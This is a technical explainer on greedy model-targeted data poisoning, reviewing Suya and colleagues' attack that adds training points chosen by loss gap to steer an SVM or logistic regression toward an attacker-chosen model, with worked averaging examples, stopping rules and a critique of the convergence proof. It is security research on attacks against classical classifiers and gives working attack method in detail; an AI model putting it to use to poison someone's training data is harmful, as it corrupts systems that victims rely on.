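# Greedy data poisoning that steers a convex classifier to a chosen target model

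## Background: poisoning a classifier by aiming at a chosen model

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker adds their own examples to the data without touching the victim's code or finished model. The victim then trains as usual, and the resulting model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Any system that learns from material sent in by strangers is at risk. Spam filters were an early case, because they are later retrained on the mail they sort.

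In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has turned up in past spam and in past legitimate mail. Their attack emails contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim would file such a message as spam, quite correctly, and at the next retraining every word in it would look a little more like a sign of spam. Legitimate mail uses the same words, so it began to land in the spam folder. With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails made the filter useless for most people. (They were enormous emails, though. In one version about 200 of them held over six times as many words as the whole original collection.)

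Nelson and colleagues could work out which words to include because SpamBayes scores each word separately. Most classifiers fit all their parameters together, which makes it much harder to predict how one extra example will change the finished model. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) proposed that the attacker first choose the faulty model they want the victim to have. The attacker then adds points one at a time, each time choosing the point on which the current model's loss most exceeds the target's. The attack is greedy because it takes the best single point at each step and never revises an earlier choice. For convex losses with suitable regularization, Suya and colleagues proved that the attack brings the trained model as close as the attacker likes to any target that training could produce.

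### Regularized training

Take a task with two classes. An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers (the features) and the label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ, one per feature, and predicts the sign of the weighted sum ⟨θ, x⟩. The product y⟨θ, x⟩ is the margin: positive when the prediction is right, negative when it is wrong. A loss function l(θ; x, y) turns the margin into a cost. Two losses matter here:

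- the hinge loss, max(1 − y⟨θ, x⟩, 0), which the linear support vector machine (SVM) uses;
- the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩)), which logistic regression uses.

As the margin falls from 2 to −3, the hinge loss rises from 0 to 4 and the logistic loss from about 0.13 to about 3.05. Both keep rising almost linearly as the margin falls further, so an example that the model gets badly wrong can have a large effect on the weights.

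The victim chooses the θ that minimizes

(1/N) · L(θ; D_c) + C_R · R(θ)

Here D_c is the clean set of N examples, and L is the total loss over a set. The regularizer R penalizes large weights and is typically ½‖θ‖², half the sum of their squares. The constant C_R sets the strength of that penalty. Under poisoning, the victim minimizes the same expression over the clean and poison points together, so the average covers more examples. One training set in the experiments of Suya and colleagues has 13,007 images, so a single added point has less than a ten-thousandth of the weight in that average. The attacker therefore needs points that strongly affect the trained model, and often needs thousands of them.

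Both losses are convex in θ. A function is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, and for such a function any local minimum is also the lowest value anywhere. Strong convexity requires the graph to curve upward everywhere at least as fast as some fixed parabola. In symbols, there is a constant μ > 0 such that for all a and b

f((a + b)/2) ≤ ½ f(a) + ½ f(b) − (μ/8)‖a − b‖²

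and setting μ = 0 gives back plain convexity. The hinge loss fails the stronger test, since it is flat wherever the margin exceeds 1, and the logistic loss flattens out too. But ½‖θ‖² passes with μ = 1, and the sum of a convex function and a strongly convex one is strongly convex. The regularized objective therefore has exactly one minimizer: the same data always give the same model. That is convenient for an attacker, who can run the victim's training at home and see what the victim will get. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and two training runs from different starting weights can end in different models.

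### The two-level problem

The most direct way to plan an attack is to write down the harm and maximize it. Let A(θ) measure how much damage a model does from the victim's point of view, for instance its error on test data. The attacker wants to

choose poison points D_p to maximize A(θ_atk),
where θ_atk minimizes (1/|D_c ∪ D_p|) · L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) + C_R · R(θ)

This is a bilevel problem. The outer optimization runs over the poison points, and its objective depends on the solution of an inner optimization, the victim's training. Every change to a poison point changes the trained model θ_atk, so the attacker must solve the training problem again to score each candidate set. Convexity makes the best θ easy to find for fixed data, but the best θ changes as the attacker changes the data, and there is usually no formula for that change. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify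 Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, point out that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no efficient general method for solving them is known.

Attackers have mostly resorted to local gradient search. They start from candidate points, compute how a small change to each feature would affect the trained model and therefore the harm done, make the change, retrain, and repeat. Each step requires the derivative of the trained weights with respect to the data, which is unwieldy. For a hundred adjustable images of 784 pixels each, it is a matrix with 78,400 columns.

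Besides being slow, the search follows the local slope and stops at the first peak it reaches, however low. Mei and Zhu's derivation for the SVM also shows that changing a training point affects the weights only if that point incurs hinge loss. A poison point that the current model classifies with a margin above 1 therefore has a derivative of zero, which gives the search no direction in which to move it. Suya and colleagues count bad local optima as a main weakness of the gradient attacks. The min-max attack of Steinhardt, Koh and Liang avoids them, but only when the aim is to raise overall error.

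### Choosing the model first

Suya and colleagues call attacks that maximize the harm directly "objective-driven", and attacks that first choose a model and then try to make the learner produce it "model-targeted". Mei and Zhu brought the target model into poisoning from machine teaching, where a teacher who knows how a student learns designs a lesson to instill a particular belief. The mathematics is the same in poisoning, with the attacker as the teacher and the learning algorithm as the student.

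One of their examples is again a spam filter, this time a logistic regression trained on 4,601 emails with 57 features, most of them word frequencies. The imaginary attacker wants the filter to ignore the word "credit", which is informative about spam. To make a target, Mei and Zhu set the frequency of "credit" to zero throughout a copy of the data and trained on the copy. The resulting weights w* put nothing on "credit" and otherwise resembled the honest ones. The attack then looked for edits to the real data that minimize

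½‖w − w*‖² + (λ/2)‖X − X_0‖²

where w stands for the weights the victim learns, X_0 for the original features and X for the edited ones. The first term is the distance from the target and the second is the attacker's effort, with λ setting the exchange rate between them. The search drove the distance to zero at an effort of 232, while simply handing the victim the doctored copy would have cost 390. It was still a gradient search on a two-level problem, however, and it altered existing emails, whereas the greedy attack only adds new examples.

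In the direct problem, attackers know neither which points to add nor what model those points will produce. If they choose a target model first, they only need to find points that make training produce it. The KKT attack of Koh, Steinhardt and Liang solves for points at which the target model satisfies the optimality conditions of training, while the greedy attack finds points by comparing losses.

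A target model can also represent almost any goal, so one method serves for several kinds of attack. An indiscriminate attack raises error on the whole population. At the other extreme, an attack makes the model get one particular known input wrong. The literature usually calls this a "targeted" attack, but the term does not refer to a target model. Most research has studied these two extremes, as *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes. A subpopulation attack lies between them. It tries to spoil the model on one subpopulation while leaving it intact elsewhere. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to each other under some measure of distance. In one of their experiments, on a standard collection of small photographs, 126 added points produced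 74% error on one subpopulation and barely changed accuracy on the rest. Suya and colleagues tried the same kind of goal on census records. They took clusters of similar people whom the clean model had correctly classified as low-income, and aimed at a model that classifies all of them as high-income.

They chose their target models using a method from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. The attacker takes training points on which the clean model has high loss, flips their labels, adds several copies of each to the clean set, and trains a model on the result. The attacker varies the loss cut-off and the number of copies until the trained model has the desired error. Such a target is attainable because training on a permitted data set has already produced it.

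A proof that the attack reaches its target doesn't help the attacker choose a good one. One model may take far more poison points to reach than another with the same error rate. Suya and colleagues left a systematic search for good targets to later work.

### What the attacker knows and may do

Suya and colleagues model poisoning as a four-step game adapted from Steinhardt, Koh and Liang. First, N clean examples are drawn from the true distribution. The attacker, who sees all of them and knows every detail of the training process, then picks a target model θ_p. Next, the attacker creates the poison points. Finally, the victim trains on the clean and poison points together to obtain the induced model, which the attacker hopes is close to θ_p.

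The attacker can only add points, because altering or deleting existing records would usually require administrative access to the victim's system, while submitting a new record often does not. The added points may have any label and any features within the permitted range. In images of digits, for example, pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, but the picture need not look like a digit. The spammers in Nelson and colleagues' work had less freedom, because the victim always labelled their messages as spam.

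The least plausible assumption is that the attacker knows all the training data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, also made this assumption and acknowledged that it is generally unrealistic. They defended it on the grounds that it gives a worst-case analysis and that a real attacker could collect a substitute data set from the same source. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, add that secrecy is a poor defence because adversaries can often reverse-engineer a system's parameters. Jagielski and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who never sees the victim's training examples and works from a separate sample of the same distribution.

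The victim in this game also has no defence and trains on every point it receives, whereas a careful victim might first discard points that look anomalous. Suya and colleagues expected that an attacker would need more points if a filter narrowed the range of usable ones. Their experiments are therefore best read as measuring how far a perfectly informed attacker can push an undefended learner. An attacker who knew less or faced a filter would probably need more points to get as far.

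### What "online" refers to

Suya and colleagues describe their attack as online. Online learning theory studies decisions made in rounds, where each decision comes before the loss for that round is known. The greedy attack fits this pattern because the attacker repeatedly trains a model, finds a point, and adds it to the training set, all on their own machine. The victim receives the whole set at once and trains on it once. The order of the points does not matter, because the training loss is a sum over examples. Working in rounds helps the attacker because they do not have to decide in advance how many points to use.

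Poisoning a learner that updates as data stream in is a different problem. Such a learner typically runs online gradient descent, moving its weights a small step after each example in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. Wang and Chaudhuri identify two consequences. The final model no longer minimizes a training objective, so the optimality conditions that earlier attacks exploited do not hold. The order of the examples also matters, so the attacker has to consider where in the stream to attack. An attacker who must act while the stream is still running also has to predict future data and model states (*Attacks on Online Learners*, 2023), whereas the greedy attacker does not.

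*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) also gives the attacker a target classifier θ*, along with full knowledge of the stream and the freedom to insert examples anywhere in it. The paper proves that if the only defence is a cap on the size of the inputs, a simple attack brings the online learner within ε of the target using a number of examples proportional to log(‖θ*‖/ε), regardless of the length of the clean stream. The attack is this fast because each new example moves the weights by a step of its own, and the learner never goes back to earlier data. A victim who trains on a fixed set minimizes the loss over all N clean examples together with the poison, so the clean data continue to pull the weights away from the target however many points the attacker adds.

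## How the attack picks each point

The greedy attack needs four things: the clean set D_c, the victim's loss function, the strength C_R of the victim's regularizer, and the target model θ_p. It begins with no poison points and repeats three steps:

1. Train on the clean set and the poison points found so far, exactly as the victim would. This gives the current model θ_t.
2. Find the permitted point (x, y) with the largest loss gap, l(θ_t; x, y) − l(θ_p; x, y).
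3. Add that point to the poison set.

Suya and colleagues call this Algorithm 1. In the first round there is no poison yet, so θ_t is the model trained on the clean data. In every later round, θ_t is the model the victim would get if the attack stopped at that moment, so the attacker always knows how far that model still is from the target.

An implementation of the loop must include the regularizer in the training in step 1, or the attacker will follow a different model from the victim's. The preprint, *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020), includes the regularizer in its proof but omits it from the printed algorithm, and the published version restores it. The implementation must also count repeated points, because the same point can easily be the best one for several rounds running, and each copy has to add its own loss to the victim's total. Both versions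 of the paper write the poison set as a mathematical set, where adding the same point twice changes nothing.

### Why subtract the target's loss

The attack adds the point where the current model's loss exceeds the target's by the most. Suppose both models have a loss of 4 on point A, while on point B the current model has a loss of 2 and the target has a loss of 0. The gap is 0 for A and 2 for B, so the attack adds B. A model that moves toward the target will fit B better. Point A has a larger loss and so contributes more to the training objective, but training on it may not move the victim's model toward the target, because the target fits A poorly too.

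For a convex loss, a point's loss gap is a lower bound on how strongly that point pulls the model toward the target. Let s run from 0 to 1 as the model moves in a straight line from θ_t to θ_p. The loss on B is 2 at the start and 0 at the end. A convex function never dips below its tangents, so the slope at the start must be at most −2. Point A has a loss gap of zero, so the bound doesn't guarantee that it pulls the model toward the target at all.

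Counting total losses leads to the same rule. Let D be all the data so far, clean and poison, and write

F(θ) = L(θ; D) + |D| · C_R · R(θ)

This is the victim's objective multiplied by the number of examples, so the same model minimizes it. The current model has the lowest F of all, and the target trails it by F(θ_p) − F(θ_t). Adding a point (x, y) changes that deficit by

−[l(θ_t; x, y) − l(θ_p; x, y)] + C_R · [R(θ_p) − R(θ_t)]

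The second bracket doesn't depend on which point the attacker adds, so adding the point with the largest loss gap reduces the target's deficit most. But the sum compares only two models. After the attacker adds this point, a third model may have the lowest total, so they have to retrain and compare again.

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (2022) uses the same subtraction in ordinary, harmless training to choose which examples a learner should train on next. Its rule takes the learner's loss on an example and subtracts the loss of a second model trained on separate held-out data. Examples with wrong or ambiguous labels tend to have high loss under both models, so the difference is small and the rule skips them. It also skips examples that the learner already fits well. In the greedy attack, the target model replaces the second model, and the attacker chooses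 it for the damage it does.

### Searching for the best point

Step 2 optimizes over all permitted points, so the attacker needs to know exactly which points are permitted. For images, the pixel range sets the limits, but other features may have no natural limits. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of attacks on linear classifiers, let each feature of a poison point take any value between that feature's minimum and maximum in the training and test data. The problem is interesting only with some limit, because if the loss gap could grow without bound, a few extreme points, perhaps even one, might be enough to reach the target.

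The attacker retrains only after choosing the point, so both models stay fixed during the search and the gap is an explicit formula in x and y.

For the hinge loss the formula is especially simple. Each model's loss is either zero (margin of 1 or more) or a straight line in x (margin below 1), which leaves four cases:

| Current model's margin | Target's margin | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 1 or more | 1 − y⟨θ_t, x⟩ |
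| below 1 | below 1 | y⟨θ_p − θ_t, x⟩ |
| 1 or more | 1 or more | 0 |
| 1 or more | below 1 | y⟨θ_p, x⟩ − 1, which is negative |

The gap is linear within each case, and the boundaries between cases are flat, so the attacker can run a standard solver on each case, once for y = +1 and once for y = −1, and keep the point with the largest gap. This point is the global maximum because the cases together cover every permitted point. If the maximum gap is positive, it must fall in one of the first two rows of the table.

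A linear function over a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner. For images, this means that at least one best point has every pixel fully black or fully white, with at most one exception.

The search is harder on Adult, the census dataset that Suya and colleagues used, because 53 of its 57 features are binary and many are linked, since a person has only one marital status or occupation. This makes the search a mixed integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such problems are not convex, and no known method solves all of them quickly.

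The logistic loss is curved everywhere. The current model's loss curves upward in x, and subtracting the target's loss adds a downward curve, so the difference is in general not concave and can have several peaks. Suya and colleagues searched for the maximum with Adam, a form of gradient search that adjusts its step size as it goes, and restarted it from random points to lower the risk of settling on a poor peak. This finds only an approximate maximum. They note that the attack keeps a similar convergence guarantee if the search always finds a difference of at least some fixed fraction of the true maximum. An attacker can't check that condition directly without knowing the true maximum, so for logistic regression the case for the search is mostly empirical.

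### When to stop

Suya and colleagues give three stopping rules. An attacker with a budget stops after a fixed number of points. An attacker who wants a particular model stops when the current model is ε-close to the target, meaning the maximum loss gap is at most ε. An attacker who cares only about damage stops when the current model's accuracy has fallen far enough.

The budget rule suits comparisons between attacks because every attack gets the same number of points. For instance, Suya, Zhang and colleagues allowed each attack a poisoning ratio of 3%.

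In their main experiments, Suya and colleagues used ε-closeness to decide when to stop. The check needs no extra computation, since step 2 already computes the maximum gap. It is slightly unreliable with logistic regression, because the search may miss the largest gap and the attack may then stop while the true gap is still above ε.

The thresholds varied a great deal:

| Data set | SVM | Logistic regression |
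|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| MNIST 1–7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The threshold of 0.01 for Adult means that the two models behave almost identically wherever the target does well. The threshold of 2.0 for Dogfish is much looser, and allows a point that the target classifies correctly with a margin of 1 to be misclassified by the induced model with a margin of −1. The maximum is taken over all permitted points, including ones that don't look like real photographs, so the two models may agree better on real data. Even so, the SVMs induced on Dogfish fell short of the more ambitious targets. One induced model had a test accuracy of 82.0% when its target had 78.3%, and another had 71.7% when its target had 67.2%.

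*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* used the accuracy rule, stopping the attack once the current model misclassified at least half of the chosen subpopulation in the test data. This threshold was the same for all target models, whose errors on the subpopulation ranged from 50% to 100%. In earlier runs, which required 100% error, a few outliers in the subpopulation often determined how many points the attack needed.

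Stopping early produces a model partway to the target that already does what the attacker wants. The experiments therefore included a second run with this induced model as the new target. The second run gave the smallest successful poison set in 3,736 of 12,317 cases on artificial two-dimensional data, but in only 3 of 2,736 on Adult. Aiming at the original target therefore sometimes used more poison points than necessary. The paper does not explain why the results differed so much between the datasets.

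Accuracy also depends on the data used to measure it. On Dogfish at a 3% poisoning ratio, Suya, Zhang and colleagues found that the best attack they tried raised the error to 31.8% on test images but only to 6.5% on clean training images. Their attackers could see the test data, and the attacks overfit to it. An attacker who decides when to stop using accuracy on data the attack was fitted to may do much less damage on new inputs than expected.

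### An illustration: poisoning an average

A small example, not taken from the published experiments, shows how the loop behaves and can be checked by hand. The victim estimates a single number θ from data points x between −1 and 1, using the loss ½(θ − x)² and no regularizer. The total loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the data. The ten clean points are all at 0, so the clean model is θ = 0. The attacker wants θ_p = 0.5.

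The loss gap at x is

½(θ_t − x)² − ½(θ_p − x)² = ½(θ_p − θ_t)(2x − θ_t − θ_p)

The x² terms cancel and leave a straight line in x, so the largest gap is always at one end of the range. While the current model is below the target, the line slopes upward and the best point is x = 1. In the first round the gap there is ½ × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.375. After k such points the mean is k/(10 + k):

| Poison points k | Current model | Maximum loss gap |
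|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.097 |
| 7 | 0.412 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.474 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 |

The tenth point brings the model exactly to the target. No attack could reach it with fewer points, since no permitted point is above 1. Each new point moves the mean less than the one before, from 0.091 for the first to 0.026 for the tenth, because it is averaged with more points. The attack would stop after five points if ε were 0.1 and after seven if ε were 0.05.

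In the same example, a rule that adds the point of highest loss, without subtracting the target's loss, could start with either x = 1 or x = −1, because both have a loss of 0.5 at θ = 0. If it adds x = 1, the mean rises to 0.091. The point of highest loss is then x = −1, and adding it brings the mean back to 0. Subtracting the target's loss, which is 0.125 at x = 1 and 1.125 at x = −1, makes the attack choose x = 1.

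#### A target between two steps

Now let the target be 0.45. The attack again adds copies of x = 1, and after eight of them the model is at 0.444, within 0.006 of the target. The maximum gap is about 0.003. If ε is smaller than that, the attack continues, and the ninth point carries the model past the target to 0.474. The slope of the gap changes sign, so the best point is now x = −1:

| Poison points k | Last point added | Current model | Maximum loss gap |
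|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.003 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.474 | 0.035 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.400 | 0.029 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.429 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.455 | 0.007 |
| 13 | −1 | 0.391 | 0.034 |

Adding more poison does not always bring the model closer to the target. The ninth point makes the maximum gap more than ten times larger, and the model is further from the target at k = 13 than at k = 8. The swings shrink as points are added, because a new point can move the mean by at most 2 divided by the new number of examples, which is 0.01 for 200 examples in total. An attacker can also record every round and submit only the first eight points. The convergence theorem likewise guarantees a close model at some round up to T, but not necessarily the last.

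Suya and colleagues saw the gap decline steadily on real data. Their clean sets had between 1,800 and 15,682 examples, so a single point probably had too little weight to cause swings this large.

The greedy choice also keeps the attack from finding an exact solution here. Nine points can produce a mean of exactly 0.45 if eight are at 1 and the ninth is at 0.55, but the attack never picks 0.55 because the point with the largest gap is always at an end of the range.

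#### A target out of reach

Finally, suppose the attacker chooses the target θ_p = 1.5, which is unattainable because no data between −1 and 1 can have a mean of 1.5. The attack still runs, adding points at x = 1 from a starting gap of 0.375. It produces the same models and maximum gaps as it did for the target of 0.5, because 0.5 and 1.5 are equally far from x = 1 and so have the same loss there. After ten points the model is at 0.5 and the maximum gap is zero, so the attack has fully succeeded by the ε-closeness rule even though the model is one unit away from the target.

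The rule goes wrong because the maximum loss gap measures distance in only one direction. It shows whether the current model does worse than the target anywhere in the permitted range. At θ = 0.5, the two models tie at x = 1 and the target does worse everywhere else, so the current model never does worse. The distance in the other direction is large, because the target's loss exceeds the current model's by 2 at x = −1.

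If the attacker ignored the stopping rule and added an eleventh point at x = 1, the model would rise to 0.524 and the maximum gap would turn slightly negative. When training uses no regularizer, a negative maximum gap proves that the target is unattainable. An attainable target has the lowest total loss on some data set, so any other model must have at least as high a loss as the target on at least one point of that set. In this example, the attacker would see the negative gap only by continuing one step after the attack appeared to succeed.

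With a regularizer, a target can also be unattainable because its weights are too large. For an SVM, this is quick to check. A model with all weights at zero has a hinge loss of 1 on every point and no penalty, so its objective is 1 on any data set. A trained model's objective can't be higher, so its penalty C_R · R(θ) is at most 1. With R(θ) = ½‖θ‖² and C_R = 0.09, the strength that Suya, Zhang and colleagues used for most of their SVMs, no training set can produce a weight vector longer than about 4.7. A target that passes this check may still be unattainable. Targets trained on relabelled copies of the data avoid overly large weights if the attacker trains them with the victim's regularizer.

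## What the convergence theorem proves

The attack could not reach the target of 1.5 because no permitted data could produce it. Suya and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that when some permitted data set could produce the target, the greedy attack gets as close to it as the attacker likes. The theorem also shows that at least one of the models trained in the first T rounds has a maximum loss gap of order log T / T. The proof rewrites the attack as an online learning problem and applies a standard result about such problems.

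### Closeness, attainability and regret

Let G(θ) be the maximum loss gap of a model θ:

G(θ) = max over permitted (x, y) of [l(θ; x, y) − l(θ_p; x, y)]

A model is ε-close if G(θ) is at most ε. This one-way measure covers the direction an attacker needs, because the permitted points include wrongly labelled ones. Suppose the target SVM classifies a low-income person as high-income with a margin of 1 or more. If that person is labelled "high income", the target's hinge loss on them is zero, so an ε-close model's loss is at most ε. If ε is below 1, the ε-close model's margin is positive and it makes the same mistake.

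A model is attainable at strength C_R if it is the only minimizer of (1/|D|) · L(θ; D) + C_R · R(θ) for some permitted training set D. (The preprint's definition left out "only", although its proof relied on it.) The set D doesn't have to contain the clean examples. In the averaging example, with no regularizer, a target of 1 is attainable because a training set made up entirely of 1s has a mean of 1. The ten clean zeros always keep the victim's mean below 1, but it approaches 1 as the attacker adds points at 1.

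Attainability therefore does not account for the attacker's budget. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) addresses the harder question of which target parameters poisoning can achieve in practice and derives an easily computable threshold for it.

The last definition comes from online learning. If a learner plays the model θ_j in round j and that round's loss function turns out to be ℓ_j, its regret is

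∑ ℓ_j(θ_j) − min over θ of ∑ ℓ_j(θ)

or the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. Follow-the-leader is the rule that always plays the model with the lowest total loss over the past rounds.

### The proof

Round 0 contains all the clean data at once. Its loss function is

ℓ_0(θ) = L(θ; D_c) + N · C_R · R(θ)

and the learner plays the clean model θ_c. (In the preprint the learner starts from a random model, but the algebra there uses the clean model's loss in this round.) Each later round contains one poison point:

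ℓ_j(θ) = l(θ; x_j, y_j) + C_R · R(θ)

The victim minimizes the average loss plus a regularization penalty. Multiplying this objective by the number of examples gives a sum in which each example contributes its loss and one copy of the penalty. After j − 1 poison points, follow-the-leader minimizes this same sum, so the model it plays in round j is the one the victim would get by retraining.

Now compare the learner with the target. In round j the learner's excess loss over the target is

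E_j = ℓ_j(θ_j) − ℓ_j(θ_p) = G(θ_j) + C_R · [R(θ_j) − R(θ_p)]

The maximum gap G appears because the attack chose the point where the gap is largest. This is the only step that uses the greedy rule. In round 0 the target does worse than the clean model, by

Δ = L(θ_p; D_c) − L(θ_c; D_c) + N · C_R · [R(θ_p) − R(θ_c)]

Let α(T) be an upper bound on the regret. The target can't have a lower total than the best model in hindsight, so the learner's total excess over the target is at most α(T). Moving the round 0 term to the other side gives

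E_1 + E_2 + … + E_T ≤ α(T) + Δ

The smallest of T numbers is at most their average, so some round has an excess of at most (α(T) + Δ)/T. This bound goes to zero as T grows, because Δ is fixed and the regret α(T) grows only like log T. The last step is to show that a small excess E_j implies a small gap G(θ_j). Without a regularizer the two are equal, so the proof is finished.

In the averaging example with a target of 0.5, the target's total loss on the ten clean zeros is 1.25 and the clean model's is 0, so Δ = 1.25. The maximum gaps in the first ten rounds fall from 0.375 to 0.014 and add up to 1.445. The regret is the difference between that sum and Δ, which is 0.195. The average gap is 0.144, so at least one of the ten models must have a gap no larger than that, and six do.

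#### The best round and the missing term

The averaging step shows that at least one of the T models is ε-close, but not necessarily the last one. The preprint states that the classifier trained after T steps is ε-close, which its proof doesn't establish. The published theorem's wording, "after at most T steps", matches the proof.

Both versions also print a formula for ε that uses only the loss difference L(θ_p; D_c) − L(θ_c; D_c) instead of the full Δ. The preprint's appendix derives the missing term, N · C_R · [R(θ_p) − R(θ_c)], but the theorem statement omits it. The term doesn't grow with T, so the attack converges at the same rate either way, but the printed ε is too small if the target has larger weights than the clean model, as in the averaging example. With the regularizer ½θ² and C_R = 0.25, that example has a loss difference of 1.25 and a missing term of 0.31, a fifth of the total.

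Suya and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a target with lower loss on the clean data is easier to reach. With the missing term restored, the relevant quantity is the loss plus the penalty. They used their conclusion to improve the label-flipping method for making targets. Their version selects high-loss points under a model that it updates along the way, instead of always under the clean model. The resulting targets have the desired error rate but a much lower loss on the clean data.

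The bound also grows with the size of the clean set. Δ is a sum over the N clean examples, so doubling the clean set while keeping its make-up the same doubles Δ, and roughly doubles the number of poison points the bound requires to reach the same ε.

### Why the regret stays small

Follow-the-leader can do very badly when the losses are merely convex. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1 and each round's loss is zθ, where z is 0.5 in the first round and then alternates between −1 and 1. After the first round, follow-the-leader alternates between θ = −1 and θ = 1 and incurs a loss of 1 every time, while θ = 0 incurs none. The regret therefore grows in proportion to T. A bound of that kind would be useless here, because dividing it by T would leave a constant.

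Suya and colleagues warn that without strong convexity, the learned weights can change drastically from one round to the next and the attack may not converge. An unregularized SVM runs this risk because the hinge loss is piecewise linear and therefore not strongly convex.

Strong convexity prevents the jumps. Let F_j be the sum of the losses from round 0 to round j. The regret of follow-the-leader is exactly

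∑ from j = 1 to T of [F_j(θ_j) − min F_j]

Each term is the price of having chosen θ_j before seeing the jth poison point. Since θ_j minimizes the sum of all the earlier losses, any slope of F_j at θ_j comes from the new point alone. Call M the steepest that slope can be. With R(θ) = ½‖θ‖², F_j is strongly convex with constant C_R(N + j). A strongly convex function with constant σ and slope g at some point is at most ‖g‖²/(2σ) above its minimum there, so

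α(T) ≤ (M²/(2C_R)) · ∑ 1/(N + j) ≤ (M²/(2C_R)) · ln(1 + T/N)

The regret grows slowly because each new point is added to a longer sum and moves the model less.

Suya and colleagues took their regret bound from a 2017 survey by McMahan. In the notation here it is (M²/(2C_R)) · (1 + ln T), which does not account for the clean examples' share in the sum. The sharper version above is much tighter at realistic sizes. On MNIST 1–7, with 13,007 clean images and the 5,458 poison points the attack used for a target with 10% error, the factor 1 + ln T is 9.6, while the sharper version's ln(1 + T/N) is 0.35.

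Even the sharper bound is loose. The longest permitted image, all white, has a length of 28, which makes M about 28.3 when C_R = 0.09. The regret part of the bound is then about 0.29 per round, or 7.8 with the published factor, and Δ/T must still be added. By that point, the attack's actual maximum gap was 0.1. The theorem explains why the attack keeps approaching the target, but an attacker couldn't use it to predict how many points they would need on this data.

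#### The conditions

The logarithmic regret holds in two cases:

- the loss is convex and Lipschitz, and the regularizer is strongly convex;
- the loss itself is strongly convex, and the regularizer is convex.

A loss is Lipschitz if it can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the distance the weights move. For the hinge and logistic losses, that multiple is the length of the feature vector x, so the length of permitted feature vectors must be bounded. In a summary on their research group's website, Suya and colleagues require the loss to be both Lipschitz and strongly convex. The hinge and logistic losses aren't strongly convex, so in the published theorem the regularizer provides the strong convexity. Many SVM programs fit an intercept without penalizing it. Their objective isn't strongly convex in the intercept, so the standard argument doesn't cover them as it stands.

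The proof is not limited to two classes. Suya and colleagues note that the method also applies to problems with more classes, and to regression if the attacker treats the value to be predicted as another feature. If the attacker can first delete clean examples, the remaining examples are a more favourable starting set, and the theorem still applies to them.

The regret argument above works unchanged if the victim must choose θ from a fixed convex set, but it fails when the constraints depend on the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, describe the greedy attack as limited to learners without constraints, which seems too strong. They study constrained learners in intelligent transportation systems, where the constraints can depend on the training data. For example, a model that predicts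 the queue at a traffic light has to respect limits on the length of the green phase.

Wang and colleagues' own attack alters existing records and returns to the two-level problem. The trained model may then have kinks as a function of the data. For example, a learner that outputs the smallest y satisfying y ≥ x and y ≥ −x outputs |x|, which has no derivative at zero but has a slope on each side. Wang and colleagues use these one-sided slopes to choose each alteration, and give conditions under which the attack converges to any attainable target. They define attainable in much the same way, to mean that some permitted data produce the target. But they also cap the total size of the alterations, and a tight cap could exclude those data.

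### From excess loss to loss gap

With a regularizer, the excess E_j equals the gap G(θ_j) plus C_R · [R(θ_j) − R(θ_p)]. This added term is negative if the target has larger weights than the current model, so the excess could be small even when the gap is large.

Attainability limits how much it can conceal. Suppose the target minimizes the regularized objective on some data set D. Any other model θ then has an objective at least as high on D, so its average loss gap on D is at least C_R · [R(θ_p) − R(θ)]. The maximum gap is at least the average, which means

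G(θ) ≥ C_R · [R(θ_p) − R(θ)]

and the excess is never negative. The theorem needs a little more than this. It needs a constant γ > 0 such that the excess is always at least γ times the gap. The bound on the best round then becomes

ε = (α(T) + Δ)/(γT)

The preprint obtains γ from two lemmas. The first shows that, for any two attainable models with different penalties, the maximum loss gap from the model with the smaller penalty to the one with the larger, divided by the difference in penalties, is strictly greater than C_R. The second defines C as the infimum of this ratio over all such pairs (the greatest number that no ratio falls below) and sets γ = 1 − C_R/C. But ratios can all exceed C_R and still come arbitrarily close to it, in which case C equals C_R, γ is zero, and the formula for ε divides by zero.

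A calculation not in the paper shows that this does happen. If the averaging example has the regularizer ½θ² with C_R = 0.25, the trained model is 0.8 times the mean of the data, so the attainable targets run from −0.8 to 0.8. For a positive target θ_p and a model θ just below it, the ratio is (2 − θ − θ_p)/(θ + θ_p), which falls toward (1 − θ_p)/θ_p as θ approaches the target. The limit is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 0.25, equal to C_R, for a target of 0.8. The preprint takes the infimum over all attainable pairs, so its γ is zero for this learner, whatever the target.

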